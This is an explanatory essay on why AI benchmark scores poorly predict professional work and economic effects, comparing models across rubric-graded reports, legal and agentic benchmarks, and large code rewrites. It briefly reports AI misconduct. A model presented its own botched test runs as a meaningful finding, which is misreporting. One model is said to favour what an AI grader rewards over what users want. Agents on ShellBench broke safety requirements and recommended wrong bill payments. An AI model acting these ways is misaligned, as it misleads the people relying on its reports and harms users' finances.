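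### Why 65% of a rubric is still rejected work

A model that scores 65% on a rubric may have done less than 65% of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easier ones, as Hong and colleagues point out. Models could suggest promising directions for research, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, and it set the limit on the length of their output too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. This error matters far more than one line on a rubric, because it makes the report's main conclusion wrong. A supervisor might praise the code, charts and layout but would still have to reject the report.

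Many small defects can have the same effect as one big one. Suppose a report must satisfy 20 requirements before Epoch can publish it, and a model has the same chance of meeting each one, independent of the others. If that chance is 82%, about 2% of its reports would satisfy all 20. If it is 97%, 54% would. Real defects tend to occur together, so more reports would be flawless than this calculation predicts, but a model can still have a good average and produce almost no acceptable work. This helps explain Fable 5's 3% on AA-Briefcase.

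A rejected draft can still save time. The employer gains if a person needs an hour to repair a report that would have taken a day to write, but may lose if the person must check every figure and run the experiment again. The rubric score doesn't distinguish these cases because it leaves out repair time.

Epoch's choice of tasks also partly explains why no model reached the standard on any of them. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes models look further from replacing people than they are.

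The size of the gap between Astra and Fable is also uncertain. With only 11 tasks, one or two unusual results can move an average by several points. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. Epoch's house style and standards also differ from those of other employers. An insurance company might care much more about whether the agent had read every clause of a contract than about elegant charts.

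### Tests on which Astra leads

GPT-6.2 Astra leads in OpenAI's own results, the most relevant of which come from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that all the models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on it across more than 50 industries. In November, OpenAI said that Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the current version, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

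The comparison was slightly uneven. Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a lower one, which makes Astra's lead more impressive. But Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. The omission probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If Fable averaged 70% on its 113 tasks, perfect scores on the other nine would have raised its average to only 72%.

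OpenAI used the partial-credit score, and the order of models can change when only finished tasks count. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives both measures for slightly older models:

| Model | Tasks passed | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41.8% | 69.8% |
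| Hunyuan Hy4 | 41.0% | 70.3% |

Opus 5.5 passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra but had a lower partial-credit score. Terra and Hy4 also rank in a different order on the two measures. All of these rankings are uncertain, because only six tasks separate the first model from the sixth and the margin of error on each pass rate is about nine points.

Astra's lead was larger in law. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark built from data from the legal-software company Harvey, has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. A panel of three judges checks each document against every requirement, and a document with a serious invented fact gets no credit. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. This result is surprising given Astra's high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but the legal tasks come with the relevant documents, so a model has less need to rely on its memory.

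GDPval doesn't show which of the two is better at professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal second version, but the published comparison includes only OpenAI models. That gain conflicts with Epoch's results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra.

Models rank in still different orders on other tests of office and everyday work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, ten points more than GPT-6 Astra. Two months earlier, Fable 5.1 had trailed Astra by ten points on the same benchmark. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on ShellBench in a harness called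 Pi, but Fable 5.2 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Test | How it scores the work | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Statistical fit to many benchmarks | GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 | Roughly tied |
| Epoch Automation Reports | People apply the employer's rubric | GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 | Fable ahead by 17 points |
| Agents' Last Exam | Partial credit for verifiable outcomes | GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 | Astra ahead by 5.5 points |
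| Harvey LAB-AA | Judges require every criterion | GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 | Astra passes over twice as often |
| AutomationBench | Share of objectives completed | GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 | Fable ahead by 10 points |
| ShellBench | Success at personal tasks | GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 | Depends on the harness |

Astra may do best where grading follows fixed criteria, which could explain its lead on Agents' Last Exam and its weaker showing when Epoch's staff judged its work. According to thezvi, it is very good at producing what an AI grader will value, which may differ from what the user wanted. But AutomationBench also has fixed objectives, and the older Astra trailed Fable 5.2 on it. The evaluations differ in both tasks and graders, so nobody can tell from these results how much each contributes. Developers also choose which results to publish, and thezvi notes that OpenAI selected its charts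 to some extent.

Cost could reverse some of these rankings. If Astra really costs a twentieth as much per task as Fable, a buyer could have it make 20 attempts for the price of one by Fable. That helps only if the buyer can quickly identify the best attempt. Good tests make that possible for a program, but comparing legal memos is slow.

### Large programs finished in days

Low automation rates seem hard to reconcile with some of the software that agents produced in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code.

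GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two to do the same work.

Companies depend on these products, so they are stronger evidence than a benchmark score that AI can do long, useful work. The estimate of time saved is less certain, because the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But an error of that size could not explain the gap between 11 days and a year.

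Both projects started from a program that already worked. As in MirrorCode, the old version showed what the new one should do in almost every case, and the developers did not need to find out what customers wanted. Bun's port averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 lines a minute over an eight-hour day. No engineer can review code carefully at that speed, so automatic tests must have caught most of the errors. Without them, one supervisor would have had to trust the agents or spend months reading the code.

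The supervisor still chose Rust, decided that the rewrite was worth doing, split up the job, noticed when agents were repeating work without making progress, and judged when the result was safe to release. Benchmarks don't include this work, and it is unclear how much of the success depended on it. A useful experiment would give the same rewrite to agents alone, to agents with an ordinary engineer, and to agents with the person who knows the program best.

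Anthropic reported a project with less to copy from. One of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, permanent file storage and a login screen. Operating systems are well documented, though, and the prototype didn't have to satisfy customers who keep valuable files on it.

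Trials outside programming are harder to judge. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff about which parks and water projects cities plan to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. The model did an impressive amount of work unsupervised, but whether it succeeded depends on whether anyone subscribes, which no grader could know when the model finished.

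### Why economic effects may lag behind scores

Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks were never well suited to tracking economic effects. Benchmark makers often design tests to separate new models from old ones, and a test can do that without including anything an employer would pay for. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers train models for those tasks. On this view, one would expect modest economic change after a rapid rise in scores.

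Acceptance thresholds add to the delay. Suppose a client normally pays a freelancer $600 for a project. The client could try an agent first, at a cost of $100 for the agent and $80 for someone to check the result, and hire the freelancer whenever the agent fails. With a 16% success rate, the average cost would be $180 plus 84% of $600, or $684. Trying the agent first would save money only if its success rate were above 30%.

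In this example, a model could improve from 2% to 29% on the Remote Labor Index and a sensible client would still not use it. A few more points could then bring it into regular use. Lowering the agent's price has the same effect as improving its ability. If the agent cost $5 instead of $100, trying it would save money at scores above about 14%, and checking its work would be the main expense.

OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, and the heaviest-using tenth about $23,000, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report on figures that the company released. Few other employers could justify such spending. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's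 headcount or 30% of its computing power. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but these suggest that staff find agents valuable even though the agents fail at many tasks.

An agent also needs access to a company's files, accounts and software, and the company has to trust it with them. In ShellBench, about 10% of the attempts that reached the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. On one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. An employer might therefore let an agent draft payments but would still have a person approve them, and that person's time would limit the saving.

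Mollick adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. A surveyor also visits sites and a sales manager also talks to customers, so even a model that did all their computer work perfectly would replace only some of what they do. Slow economic change could therefore mean that models lack an important ability, that capable models are expensive, hard to connect or not yet trusted, or both.

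### How well each kind of score predicts

The evidence that either kind of score predicts professional work is strongest for comparisons between model generations. The models that most often matched professionals in the Remote Labor Index are among the newest, and newer models also score higher on exam questions, puzzles and long programming tasks. A firm deciding whether to replace last year's model could rely on almost any of these tests, although release dates might be nearly as useful.

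Neither kind of score reliably separates rival models released around the same time. The ECI, which includes both short and agentic tests, could not distinguish Fable 5.2 from GPT-6.2 Astra, and tests of professional work rank the two differently. Results on one test of professional work don't predict results on another well either. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 passed equally many tasks on Agents' Last Exam, yet Opus was 124 points ahead on AA-Briefcase. Using a long-task benchmark instead of a quiz therefore isn't enough for a buyer to choose between rival models unless the benchmark's tasks resemble the buyer's own.

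Precisely comparing how well the two kinds of score predict professional work would require many models of the same age, each with a short-test score, a long-task score and human judgements of its professional work. Epoch's study had six models. With so few, even a correlation of 0.8 between a benchmark and the quality of real work would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.98. Testing 30 models by hand would narrow the interval a lot but take five times as much grading.

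OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of time horizons against real work. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. METR had already estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like these to argue that METR's chart, and the forecasts that rely on it, greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because from June to October the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly than forecasts had implied.

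METR and OpenAI may measure task length differently. METR times newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers in the small trial. If OpenAI's hours refer to its own researchers, a three-hour task might take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, and the results would roughly agree. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they chose harder ones, the success rate would understate the progress, which could also explain the slow growth. Naam's argument is still a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for an ordinary workplace.

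The type of task affected success more than its length did. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training and in 25% when writing code for the systems that run models, a gap of 54 points. The gap between shorter and longer tasks was 11 points. In the Remote Labor Index, success also depended on the kind of project and hardly at all on the hours it required. A handful of an employer's own past assignments, judged by the people who would have to use the results, is likely to be a better guide for that employer than a model's exam score or time horizon.
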